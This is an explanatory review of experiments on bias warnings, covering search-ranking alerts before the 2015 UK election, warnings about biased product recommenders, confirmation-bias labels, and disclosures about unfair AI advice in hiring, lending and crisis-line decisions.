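The largest experiment on bias warnings concerned web searches before an election, where a slanted ranking could influence votes. In other experiments, researchers warned shoppers about recommendations that served the shop's interests, or warned searchers about their own habit of choosing results they agree with.

### An election on a mock search engine

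In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that slanted rankings of search results could shift people's voting preferences. They called this the search engine manipulation effect. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) tested whether bias alerts could reduce it.

The 3,600 participants, most of them Americans, took part online in the days before the British general election of May 2015. They read short, neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the leaders of the two main parties, and chose which one they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes researching both men on a mock search engine before choosing again.

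The search engine offered 30 real web pages over five pages of results. Four raters had scored web pages from −5 (favours Cameron) to +5 (favours Miliband), and the researchers kept the 15 that most strongly favoured each man. Everyone had access to the same 30 pages, but the order varied. One group saw them ranked from most pro-Cameron to most pro-Miliband, another saw the reverse, and the rest saw results that alternated between the two candidates.

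The researchers also randomly assigned 1,200 people to each of three versions of the site:

- The first had no alert.
- The second had a banner with a caution symbol and a message that the ranking was biased towards one candidate, whom it named.
- The third had the same banner, plus a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured.

People with alternating results saw a banner stating that the page did not appear to be biased.

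The main measure was the growth in votes for the candidate whom the ranking favoured:

(x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people with slanted rankings who chose the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ is the number who chose that candidate afterwards. If support rose from 100 people to 139, the growth would be 39%. Each row below covers the 800 people who saw slanted rankings in that version:

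| Version | Switched to the favoured candidate | Switched away | Net switch | Growth in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 182 (22.8%) | 29 (3.6%) | 19.1% | 39.0% |
| Banner | 120 (15.0%) | 32 (4.0%) | 11.0% | 22.1% |
| Banner and labels | 102 (12.8%) | 50 (6.3%) | 6.5% | 13.8% |

The banner alone reduced the growth by more than two-fifths, and the banner with labels reduced it by almost two-thirds. Both reductions and the difference between them were highly significant.

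Only alternating the results eliminated the effect. Of the 400 people who saw alternating results without an alert, 91 still changed their vote, but 52 moved to Miliband and 39 to Cameron, so the changes mostly cancelled out.

The banner and the labels seem to have worked in different ways. People who saw only the banner divided their time and clicks among the results much as people without an alert did, so they probably just gave less weight to what they read. People with labels spent more time on lower results, especially from the 16th onwards, where the labels switched to the other candidate. The labels also guided them to results that the ranking had pushed down the list.

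Epstein and colleagues suggest that alerts may also provoke reactance, the tendency to resist persuasion by doing the opposite. More people switched away from the favoured candidate with labels than without an alert, but there is no sign that participants overcorrected on average. When people saw labels on alternating results, about 10% switched in each direction. With slanted results and labels, 12.8% switched towards the favoured candidate and only 6.3% away, so the ranking still had some influence.

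The conditions favoured a large effect because the researchers used the most one-sided pages they had, participants could not change the search query, and most knew little about Miliband. Epstein and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how much ranking bias can influence undecided voters. The conditions also favoured the alerts, which were always right because the researchers had arranged the rankings themselves. Participants saw the alerts during only one search, so the experiment can't show whether people would start to ignore them over time.

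### People who noticed the bias themselves

After the search, the researchers asked participants whether anything about the results had bothered them. Participants counted as aware of the bias if they answered yes and explained why with a term such as "biased", "slanted" or "pro-Cameron".

| Version | Showed awareness | Growth in votes, aware | Growth in votes, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 8.1% | 67.9% | 36.8% |
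| Banner | 21.5% | 16.7% | 23.6% |
| Banner and labels | 23.4% | 15.9% | 13.3% |

Without an alert, the growth was almost twice as large among people who noticed the bias as among those who did not. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people trust search engines so much that they take a slant towards a candidate as a sign that the candidate is good. An alert presents the slant as a fault, which could explain why noticing the bias no longer helped the favoured candidate.

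This explanation is speculative, because the researchers did not control who noticed the bias. People who noticed it also clicked more on lower results, so they may have differed from other participants in how they searched or how interested they were. Some may have remarked on the slant because they had just found it convincing. The group that noticed the bias without an alert was also small (fewer than 100 people), and the 95% confidence interval for its growth runs from 51% to 85%.

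The awareness test must also have missed many people who knew about the bias, since fewer than a quarter of those shown a banner about it at the top of the page passed. Some of the others had presumably read the banner but were not bothered by the bias because the site had disclosed it. Even so, the result is reason to doubt that observant users can do without an alert.

### Disputes over the size of the effect

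The computer scientist Katharina Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, criticises the 2015 paper, which used the same measure of growth in votes but wrongly interpreted it as the proportion of undecided voters whom a ranking can sway. In the paper's first experiment, two groups of 34 people saw rankings that favoured different candidates. Support for the favoured candidate rose from 8 to 22 in one group and from 23 to 24 in the other. The growth is 15/31, or 48%, but the net change is only 15 of 68 people, or 22%. Zweig also objects to combining the two groups, since anyone who manipulated a real election would favour only one candidate.

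The 2017 results can be misread in the same way. The net switch was 19.1%, though a growth of 39.0% sounds as if two in five voters changed sides. The growth figure is a better guide to the winning margin. In a two-candidate race, each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so a net switch of 19.1% changes the margin by about 38 percentage points. The 2015 paper used the measure to estimate margins, and despite Zweig's objection, that calculation roughly works for an evenly divided two-way race.

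Zweig's criticism is more damaging to the 2015 experiment in India, where 2,150 people chose among three candidates just before a real election. Zweig calculates that slanted rankings moved only 2% to 4% of all participants towards the favoured candidate, and traces the paper's claim of shifts of "20% or more" to an analysis that left out people who had moved away from that candidate. A widely quoted figure of 80% came from one of many demographic groups the researchers examined, so it could be due to chance.

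Neither Epstein nor Robertson appears to have published a reply to Zweig. The 2017 paper partly addresses the criticism, because it also reports how many people switched in each direction. Epstein has continued to present the research to lawmakers, for example in *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, which has an appendix on the method.

Other researchers have questioned whether the order of results is what changes people's minds. *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021), a preregistered experiment, compared three levels of ranking bias on five debated topics and found that people's attitudes changed by about the same amount at every level. An alert can't reduce a ranking's effect on opinions if there is no effect, so Epstein and colleagues' results may not apply far beyond choices between unfamiliar candidates.

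### Warning shoppers

An online shop may rank a product highly because it has too many in stock or earns more from it. *Personalized online product recommendations may be more deceptive than they seem* (2018), the University of British Columbia's account of a study by Bo Xiao and Izak Benbasat, reports that shoppers were largely unaware of such bias. People chose worse products but felt more confident in their choice when biased recommendations appeared to match the criteria they had entered. They were more likely to look beyond the first few pages when the shop presented biased recommendations as popular products.

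In an earlier online experiment, Xiao and Benbasat (2015), in *Designing Warning Messages for Detecting Biased Online Product Recommendations*, tested whether warnings help shoppers recognise a biased recommender. They counted both hits, where people correctly identified a biased recommender, and false alarms, where people wrongly judged an unbiased one to be biased. A simple warning increased both. Adding advice on how to check for bias increased hits and reduced false alarms, particularly when the advice emphasised what shoppers could lose by not following it. (A message framed this way might read "If you don't compare these products with others, you could end up with a worse one", instead of "If you compare, you could find a better one".)

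Signal detection theory, on which Xiao and Benbasat based their predictions, explains why both counts matter. People can get more hits by becoming better at telling biased recommenders from unbiased ones, or just by becoming readier to call any recommender biased. A measure called sensitivity separates the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A person who only guesses has a d′ of zero. The following invented figures match the direction of Xiao and Benbasat's results:

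| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Correct judgements if 1 in 10 recommenders is biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 76% |
| Simple warning | 60% | 37% | 0.59 | 63% |
| Warning with advice | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 87% |

In this example, the simple warning only makes people more suspicious, which does more harm than good because most of the recommenders are unbiased. The advice makes people more discerning.

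Shoppers who saw Xiao and Benbasat's warnings had a harder task than search engine users who saw Epstein and colleagues' alerts. The shoppers had to work out for themselves whether the recommender was biased, while search engine users who read the banner knew that the ranking was biased and in which direction. More specific information helped both groups. Searchers benefited from labels that showed where to find the other side, and shoppers from advice on how to check for bias.

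A shopper who detects bias in the recommendations still has to find a better product. According to UBC, people in the later study who did no further research, even after a warning from the site, were more likely to be misled. People who ignore warnings may also shop less carefully in other ways, so this doesn't prove that following the warning would have protected them.

Retailers who profit from biased recommendations have little reason to publish effective warnings about them. Benbasat argues that openness is in their interest, because trust and revenue fall when customers catch a company cheating. But that argument is weak if few customers notice the bias.

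### Warnings about the user's own bias

In *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*, Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2021) added warnings to search results about confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer information that supports what one already believes. These labels are not bias alerts, because the list of results was balanced and the warnings concerned the user instead of the search engine.

Participants had a strong opinion on at least one of four topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person saw 12 results on one of these topics, six on each side, in random order. In one group, the software hid the four results that agreed most strongly with the person's opinion. A label covering each hidden result warned of confirmation bias and advised choosing another item, but people could click a button to reveal the result. In a second group, the software hid four results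 at random behind the same label. The third group saw an ordinary list.

Among the 282 people in the main analysis, results that agreed with the user's opinion received 58% of clicks in the ordinary list, 54% with random hiding and 34% with targeted hiding. The share with targeted hiding was significantly lower than the other two.

Most of this drop could have occurred even if nobody had read the warnings. Only about 10% of clicks went to hidden results, whether the hiding was targeted or random. Targeted hiding left eight results visible, only two of which agreed with the user. If people had given 10% of their clicks to the hidden results and chosen among the visible ones without regard to viewpoint, about 33% of all clicks would have gone to results they agreed with, which is almost exactly the share observed.

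Targeted hiding also overcorrected. Unbiased users reading a balanced list would give each side 50% of their clicks. Users with the ordinary list were 8 percentage points away from 50%, and those with targeted hiding were 16 points away in the other direction.

To separate the label from the hiding, Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024), in *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, ran a second experiment with 307 people, some of whom saw labels on results that remained visible. The two interventions had different effects:

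| | On results that agreed with the user | On randomly chosen results |
|---|---|---|
| Label and hiding | Fewer clicks | Fewer clicks |
| Label only | Fewer clicks | No reduction |

People who saw only a warning label seem to have judged whether it fitted the result. If the result didn't support their opinion, they could see that the warning was a false alarm and click anyway. Hiding a result reduced clicks whether or not the warning was justified. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hiding results risks manipulating people, while a visible label helps them make their own choice.

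Both experiments counted clicks, so they don't show whether people understood the topics better. In the first experiment, the researchers also excluded 80 people who had spent less than a minute on the results page and 57 who had clicked on nothing. Many ordinary searchers leave that quickly or click on nothing, and a label that requires reading might do little for them.

A practical version of these labels would also have to infer the user's opinions, which might include sensitive political beliefs. Rieger and colleagues therefore suggest relying only on behaviour within a single search session, such as opening several articles that take the same side. They also recommend that designers get users' consent before hiding anything.

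### Prompting users and broadening the results

Confirmation bias can affect a search before any results appear. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people, which found that users' existing beliefs influenced the words they searched for. Someone who thinks caffeine is unhealthy is more likely to search for its risks, and a search engine that looks for the most relevant pages will then return mostly pages about risks. The correlations between beliefs and search terms were modest (0.13 to 0.34), but the terms affected later choices. Among students told to search for the benefits of caffeine, 52% then chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those told to search for its risks.

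Leung and Urminsky first tested whether users could correct the problem themselves. Asking 130 people about caffeine and having half of them do a second search did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs. In another study, 431 people searched for either caffeine's benefits or its risks. Some were first to consider how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs, while others got this question only at the end. Average beliefs afterwards, where higher numbers mean healthier, were:

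| | Searched for benefits | Searched for risks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question at the end | 5.16 | 3.49 | 1.67 |
| Question before searching | 4.76 | 3.89 | 0.87 |

The prompt reduced the gap by almost half, a larger proportional reduction than the banner achieved in Epstein and colleagues' experiment. Leung and Urminsky emphasise that a substantial gap remained, but the prompt was only a single question.

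The researchers also tried changing the search results instead. Participants typed their own queries into a custom search engine, which secretly showed some of them a broader set of results. In one version, the list alternated between results for the user's query and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". People who saw this list had more favourable beliefs about caffeine than people who saw only results for their own query (4.72 against 4.22). In a study about age and mental ability, broader answers from a chatbot also changed beliefs. In both studies, people found the broader information roughly as useful and relevant as the narrower information.

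Briefly mentioning the opposing view may not be enough to counter a one-sided question. In a further study, ChatGPT's answers to such questions acknowledged the other side, but people's beliefs still moved in the direction of the question. On gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, beliefs after opposite questions differed by about half a standard deviation.

Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the algorithm works better than relying on users, but they did not test the two against each other. The prompting study measured the gap between people with opposite search terms, while the broader-results studies compared average beliefs, which can change without becoming more accurate. In the closest comparison, half of 751 people used a broad search term chosen by the researchers and the rest used their own. For each extra point of initial belief, later belief was 0.64 points higher with people's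 own search terms and 0.55 points higher with the broad one. The difference was significant but small, so earlier beliefs kept most of their influence even when people saw broad results.

### Warning users or correcting the ranking

Correcting a ranking also helps people who don't read warnings. In Epstein and colleagues' experiment, alternating the results worked better than either alert. But correcting a ranking requires control over it and agreement on what a fair order would be.

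Equal treatment is an obvious standard for an election between two candidates, but on a medical question it could make a fringe view look as credible as the scientific consensus. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Ludolph and colleagues in which half of the search results came from pro-vaccination websites and half from anti-vaccination ones. A general warning about misleading information had little or no effect on people's knowledge and attitudes unless clear facts accompanied it. A better ranking for that search would favour accurate pages, even if it looked biased to someone who counted only viewpoints.

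Users may also dislike a ranking that favours opposing views. In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), a preregistered study of 257 people with strong opinions, slanting the results against participants' views led them to read more opposing content, but there was also a trend towards fewer interactions with the results page overall. Labels showing each result's AI-predicted viewpoint made people's reading more varied, especially when the results were slanted. This finding is tentative because it appeared only in a later analysis that excluded some participants.

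Epstein and colleagues propose a browser extension for cases where a company doesn't want to correct its rankings. The extension would detect slanted results and add alerts to them, though its developers would have to define bias separately for each kind of search. Users would be able to see its mistakes, and Rieger and colleagues' participants could disregard a label that didn't fit. If a system reorders the results instead, users see only the new order and can't easily spot a mistaken correction.

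A company that wants to correct its ranking can also label the results so that users can check the balance themselves. In Epstein and colleagues' experiment, 400 people saw alternating results with a label on each. After searching, 41 switched to Miliband and 42 to Cameron.

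## Experiments with warnings about unfair or error-prone models

A searcher can partly correct for a biased ranking by scrolling down to lower-ranked results. Bias is harder for a recruiter or loan officer to correct when a system gives advice on one applicant at a time, because each recommendation may look reasonable by itself and the bias becomes visible only across many applicants. Researchers have tested several ways of warning such users that a model treats some groups unfairly or often fails on certain kinds of cases.

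### Biased advice without a warning

In a hiring experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round they picked three of five men to interview. Four of the men were equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic). The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included to disguise the purpose of the study.

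Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When a simulated AI favoured either group, participants favoured that group too. If it recommended candidates of only one race, their choices matched its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Some people followed biased recommendations that they considered poor or unimportant.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) interprets the remaining 10% as a sign that people can recognise severe bias, but that recognising it isn't enough to cancel its effect. The researchers didn't tell anyone that the AI was biased, so the experiment can't show what disclosure would do.

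The researchers tested a prompt about participants' own biases. Some people first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they link racial groups with high or low status. This made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job. That is not quite the same as a 13% drop in bias, which is how the university describes it, because choosing those candidates more often would increase the imbalance if the AI already favoured them.

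*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of a real recruitment platform, also suggests that the AI can be the main source of unfairness. It reports that recruiters who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation made the results fairer still. It did not test disclosure either.

People can also react to a biased model by rejecting too much of its advice. In the disease-screening experiment by von Felten and colleagues, half of the advice from each version of the tool was right. When participants' first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the advice 55% of the time with the balanced version, but only 12% of the time with the version that diagnosed dengue too often.

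Despite this resistance, the bias affected them. After seeing advice, their odds of choosing dengue over a cold were about twice as high with the unbalanced version as with the balanced one. Over time, dengue also became more common in the answers they gave before seeing the advice.

Participants rejected a lot of correct advice, but they had a good reason to doubt the tool because the instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe and the unbalanced version suggested it often. A warning that only told them to distrust the tool, however, might have increased their underreliance without stopping their diagnoses from shifting towards dengue.

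### Labelling a model as unfair

A label on the whole model is the simplest kind of disclosure. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) tested one on 209 people who chose between pairs of investment models. The fair model returned 50% to both men and women. The biased one returned 60% on average but gave one sex more than the other, for example 85% and 35%. Bar charts showed these returns, and some had a label above one of the models that read "This robot is unfair to a specific gender".

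| Position of the label | Chose the fair model |
|---|---|
| No label | 38.0% |
| On the biased model | 54.2% |
| On the fair model | 25.4% |

The correct label multiplied the odds of choosing the fair model by 1.9, and the false one divided them by 1.8. The false label was therefore almost as influential as the correct one, even though participants could see from two equal bars in the chart that it was wrong. Many seem to have followed the label without checking it. Others may have assumed that whoever wrote it knew something the chart left out.

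If people kept responding this way, at least 44% of the labels would have to be right for labeling to lead more people to choose fair models. With the detector from the earlier example, where 30% of alerts were right, about 34% of people would choose the fair model, fewer than with no labels. Gaba and colleagues therefore advise designers to use explicit bias warnings with caution.

The published significance tests overstate the certainty of these results because they count resamples of the same data as separate observations. But the differences are large, and each participant saw all three versions.

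The biased model also earned more on average, and participants faced no consequences for choosing it, so choosing it was not a mistake in the way that following a wrong diagnosis is. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, with no labels, people's decisions depended heavily on who gained. When they invested for themselves, only 17% of men and 26% of women chose the fair model if the bias favoured their own sex, compared with 50% of men and 69% of women if the bias was against them. A warning of unfairness may therefore have the least effect on users who benefit from the bias.

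### Explaining where the bias comes from

A loan officer usually can't choose between models and has to decide about each applicant. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested disclosure in this situation by asking 350 people to judge whether applicants would repay a small loan on time.

For some participants, the model used the applicant's gender, a protected feature that US law forbids lenders to consider. For others, it used the applicant's university, which served as a proxy for gender because some were women's colleges.

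Participants judged ten applicants, received a disclosure, and then judged ten more. In each set, the model predicted that three of the five men but only two of the five women would repay on time. The women's approval rate was therefore two-thirds of the men's. Under US law, a ratio below 80% can count as evidence of discrimination.

Everyone learned from the disclosure that the model had failed this 80% test. Some people in the university group also saw a chart showing which colleges were associated with women. About 60% of all participants saw explanations throughout, as bars that showed how each fact counted for or against the applicant.

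The table shows the effects on whether people noticed the unfairness and on how equally they approved men and women. "No change" means no statistically significant change.

| What people received | Noticing bias, gender shown | Decisions, gender shown | Noticing bias, university shown | Decisions, university shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | More | Less fair | No change | Less fair |
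| Bias disclosure, no explanations | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Bias disclosure and college chart, no explanations | – | – | More | No change |
| Bias disclosure added to explanations | No change | No change | More | Fairer |
| Bias disclosure and college chart added to explanations | – | – | More | Fairer |
| Explanations and disclosure, compared with neither | More | No change | More | No change |

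Explanations alone led people to approve fewer women, even when the explanations helped them notice the bias. Some participants seem to have adopted the model's reasoning. After seeing that the model counted a women's college against an applicant, one participant wrote that the applicant had not gone to a good college.

Adding disclosure undid this damage in the university group, but explanations and disclosure together did not lead to fairer decisions than having neither. Everyone received a disclosure halfway through, so practice may also have contributed to the improvement. Practice alone is unlikely to explain it, though, because people without explanations had just as much practice and their decisions did not become fairer.

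Knowing about the bias was not enough, partly because participants still didn't know which decisions to change. To equalise the approval rates in a set of ten, a participant needed to approve just one of the three women the model had rejected. But participants saw the applicants one at a time, so they couldn't compare the three and pick the strongest. Some in the university group also couldn't remember which colleges were for women. One recognised the name of a women's college but wasn't sure how to tell whether the model had discriminated.

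Others continued to defer to the model. One saw no reason to disagree, since "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Another thought an AI was usually better than a professional, let alone an amateur. After learning of the gender bias, one participant still rejected a woman because the explanation contained more negatives than positives, though the reverse would have been true without the bar for gender.

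People who tended to trust AI in general made less fair decisions at first, but disclosing the bias weakened this link.

### Users who would rather not know

Disclosure works only if users look at it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers with help from an AI that predicted default risk. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation.

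When their bonuses depended on repayment, however, participants asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan attributes this to wilful ignorance, which let people follow profitable advice without confronting its unfairness. They avoided explanations less when these appeared purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. Chan used real $10,000 loans from a private lender, which made the stakes more realistic than in many such experiments.

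Chan's explanations made people resist the AI, while those in Goyal and colleagues' experiment made people follow it. The reason is unclear because both the tasks and the explanations differed. Chan's results suggest that people with the most to gain from ignoring a bias disclosure would often not read it if it were behind an optional "why?" button. An alert beside the recommendation would be harder to avoid.

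### Flags instead of instructions

Designers can also change how the system words its advice, without mentioning bias. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to eight calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man with a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

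The researchers randomly varied each man's race and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim. They also trained a language model to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw its output phrased as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw a flag only if the model had marked the call for risk of violence.

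The table shows the odds of calling the police for these men relative to others. A value of 1 means equal treatment, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Advice | African-American, clinicians | African-American, non-experts | Muslim, clinicians | Muslim, non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Biased instructions | 1.54* | 1.55* | 1.49* | 1.72* |
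| Biased flags | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

If clinicians called the police for 40% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 51% of African-American men in the same circumstances. Medical training gave little protection against the biased instructions. With flags, neither group showed a significant bias.

Flags seem to have limited the biased model's influence largely because people ignored them. An instruction from the biased model to call the police multiplied the odds of calling by 2.8 for clinicians and 3.8 for non-experts, while a flag from the same model had no significant effect on either group. Non-experts also ignored flags from an unbiased model, so they lost the benefit of good advice, but those flags still influenced clinicians (odds ratio 1.57). Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call the police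 as often as the biased model suggested.

For clinicians and African-American men, the 95% confidence interval with biased flags runs from 0.76 to 1.65, so it doesn't rule out a bias as large as the one found with instructions. The experiment also measured equal treatment, not whether calling the police was the right decision.

*Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* (Nadis, 2022) reports that participants didn't know the model could be biased. Flags might therefore help with biases that developers have not yet discovered, but alerts cannot. Adam gives an example from hiring, where a note about a possible lack of experience would replace "reject this applicant". A recruiter can check that note against the applicant's CV, although a biased system might still attach it to some groups more often than others.

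### Descriptions of where a model fails

Behaviour descriptions are short statements of how a model performs on a particular kind of case. They can cover any systematic weakness, whether or not it affects a social group. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested these descriptions with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds.

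For each task, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's answers, and a third also saw descriptions of the AI's behaviour. Each participant judged 30 cases. The simulated AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, 2 of the 5 cases of one difficult kind, and 1 of the 5 cases of another. The descriptions appeared only on the ten difficult cases. A typical description gave the AI's accuracy for "this type of instance" as 20%.

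| Task | Difficult cases | Overall accuracy with descriptions | Accuracy on difficult cases, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Very short reviews; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher than people working alone, but lower than the AI's | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
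| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher than people working alone or the AI | Higher for woodpeckers, no significant difference for wrens |

(In the last column, "AI alone" means people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions.)

The woodpecker task provides the clearest evidence that overreliance fell. People could tell the two species apart on their own, but did significantly worse when they saw the AI's mistaken answers. Their accuracy recovered when they were also given descriptions. On the satellite images, people were already right about 90% of the time and could correct the AI's mistakes without help.

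The hotel reviews show how hard it can be to act on a warning. When there are only two possible answers and an AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on the 20 ordinary reviews and did the opposite on the ten difficult ones would have got 26 of 30 right, compared with 22 for someone who always followed it. Participants did not do this, perhaps because they didn't know whether they should override the AI. A message such as "The opposite answer is usually right for reviews like this" might have been more useful.

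Cabrera and colleagues also report that descriptions of the AI's weaknesses led people to rely on it more for the ordinary cases. But the two groups with AI help did not differ significantly in accuracy, either on those cases or overall, so the evidence that descriptions improve on AI advice alone comes mainly from the woodpeckers. Ratings of trust and helpfulness were about the same with and without descriptions.

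### Teaching people when to rely on a model

Cabrera and colleagues chose the difficult cases themselves. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a method that finds them automatically and teaches users what to do. It has four steps:

1. Record how people answer alone, and when they choose to use the AI's answer.
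2. Search for groups of similar cases in which people would do better if they relied on the AI more, or less.
3. Have a language model describe each group, then refine the description using examples that it wrongly includes or leaves out.
4. Teach users a rule for each group, such as ignoring the AI on highways at night.

The search looks for the greatest gain over people's existing habits:

gain = mistakes with people's usual choice − mistakes if they follow the rule

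Suppose that on 100 photographs of highways at night, people working alone are right on 80 and the AI is right on 60. If people usually follow the AI, a rule to ignore it would prevent 20 mistakes. If they already ignore it, the rule wouldn't prevent any, and the software would search for another group of photographs.

In each lesson, users answered an example and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the rule, how accurate people and the AI were on that group, and more examples. The software could also show a recommendation, such as "Ignore AI answer", beside each new case, whether or not users had taken the lessons first.

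Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
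| With recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Only the lessons on traffic lights made a statistically significant improvement over AI help alone (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). People who took them also answered faster, in about 6 seconds per image instead of 8. Simpler lessons, without rules or descriptions, did not help significantly, so practice probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

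Such rules could help less with the exam questions. The AI was so much better than people that ignoring it was rarely wise, and it gave a convincing explanation with each answer. Some rules were also too vague to give users much idea of when to doubt the AI. One was a warning that it was often wrong on a group of questions ranging from algebra to public relations.

### General disclosure or a warning about the case

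Someone choosing which model to use needs information about the whole model, and Gaba and colleagues' label had a large effect. When deciding about a single applicant, though, people need to know whether the bias has affected that applicant's result. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, general disclosure about the model led to fairer decisions only when people also had an explanation of each prediction.

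Suppose a model rejects 40 applicants, ten of them because of bias. A recruiter who knows only that the model is biased would have to review all 40 rejections to find the ten. If an alert marks 15 rejections, including eight of the ten, the recruiter can find those eight by reviewing 15 applications instead of 40. But the recruiter may check the other two less carefully than with general disclosure.

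Current rules on hiring software often produce information about a tool as a whole. New York City, for example, requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a method for auditing individual decisions. It measures how an applicant's result would change if, for example, someone of another gender had submitted the same application.

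A simpler score based on ratios detected biased decisions poorly because it ignored how close the applicant was to the cut-off. A five-point penalty changes the decision for someone who would otherwise have passed by three points, but not for someone who would have passed by thirty. An alert that accounts for this margin could appear only when the bias may have changed the outcome.

Case-by-case messages are not always better than general teaching. In Mozannar and colleagues' experiment, lessons and recommendations had similar results on the traffic-light task, and adding recommendations to the lessons did not help further. General teaching can work if it gives users a rule they can recognise and apply. In the experiments on confidence scores, general guidance on human and AI strengths also improved self-reliance.

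A summary of the model's performance seems less effective. Mozannar and colleagues had all participants, including those who received no lessons, read an introduction that gave the AI's overall accuracy and listed groups of cases where it did unusually well or badly. In the traffic-light task, people who had only this introduction and the AI's advice were right slightly less often than the AI alone.
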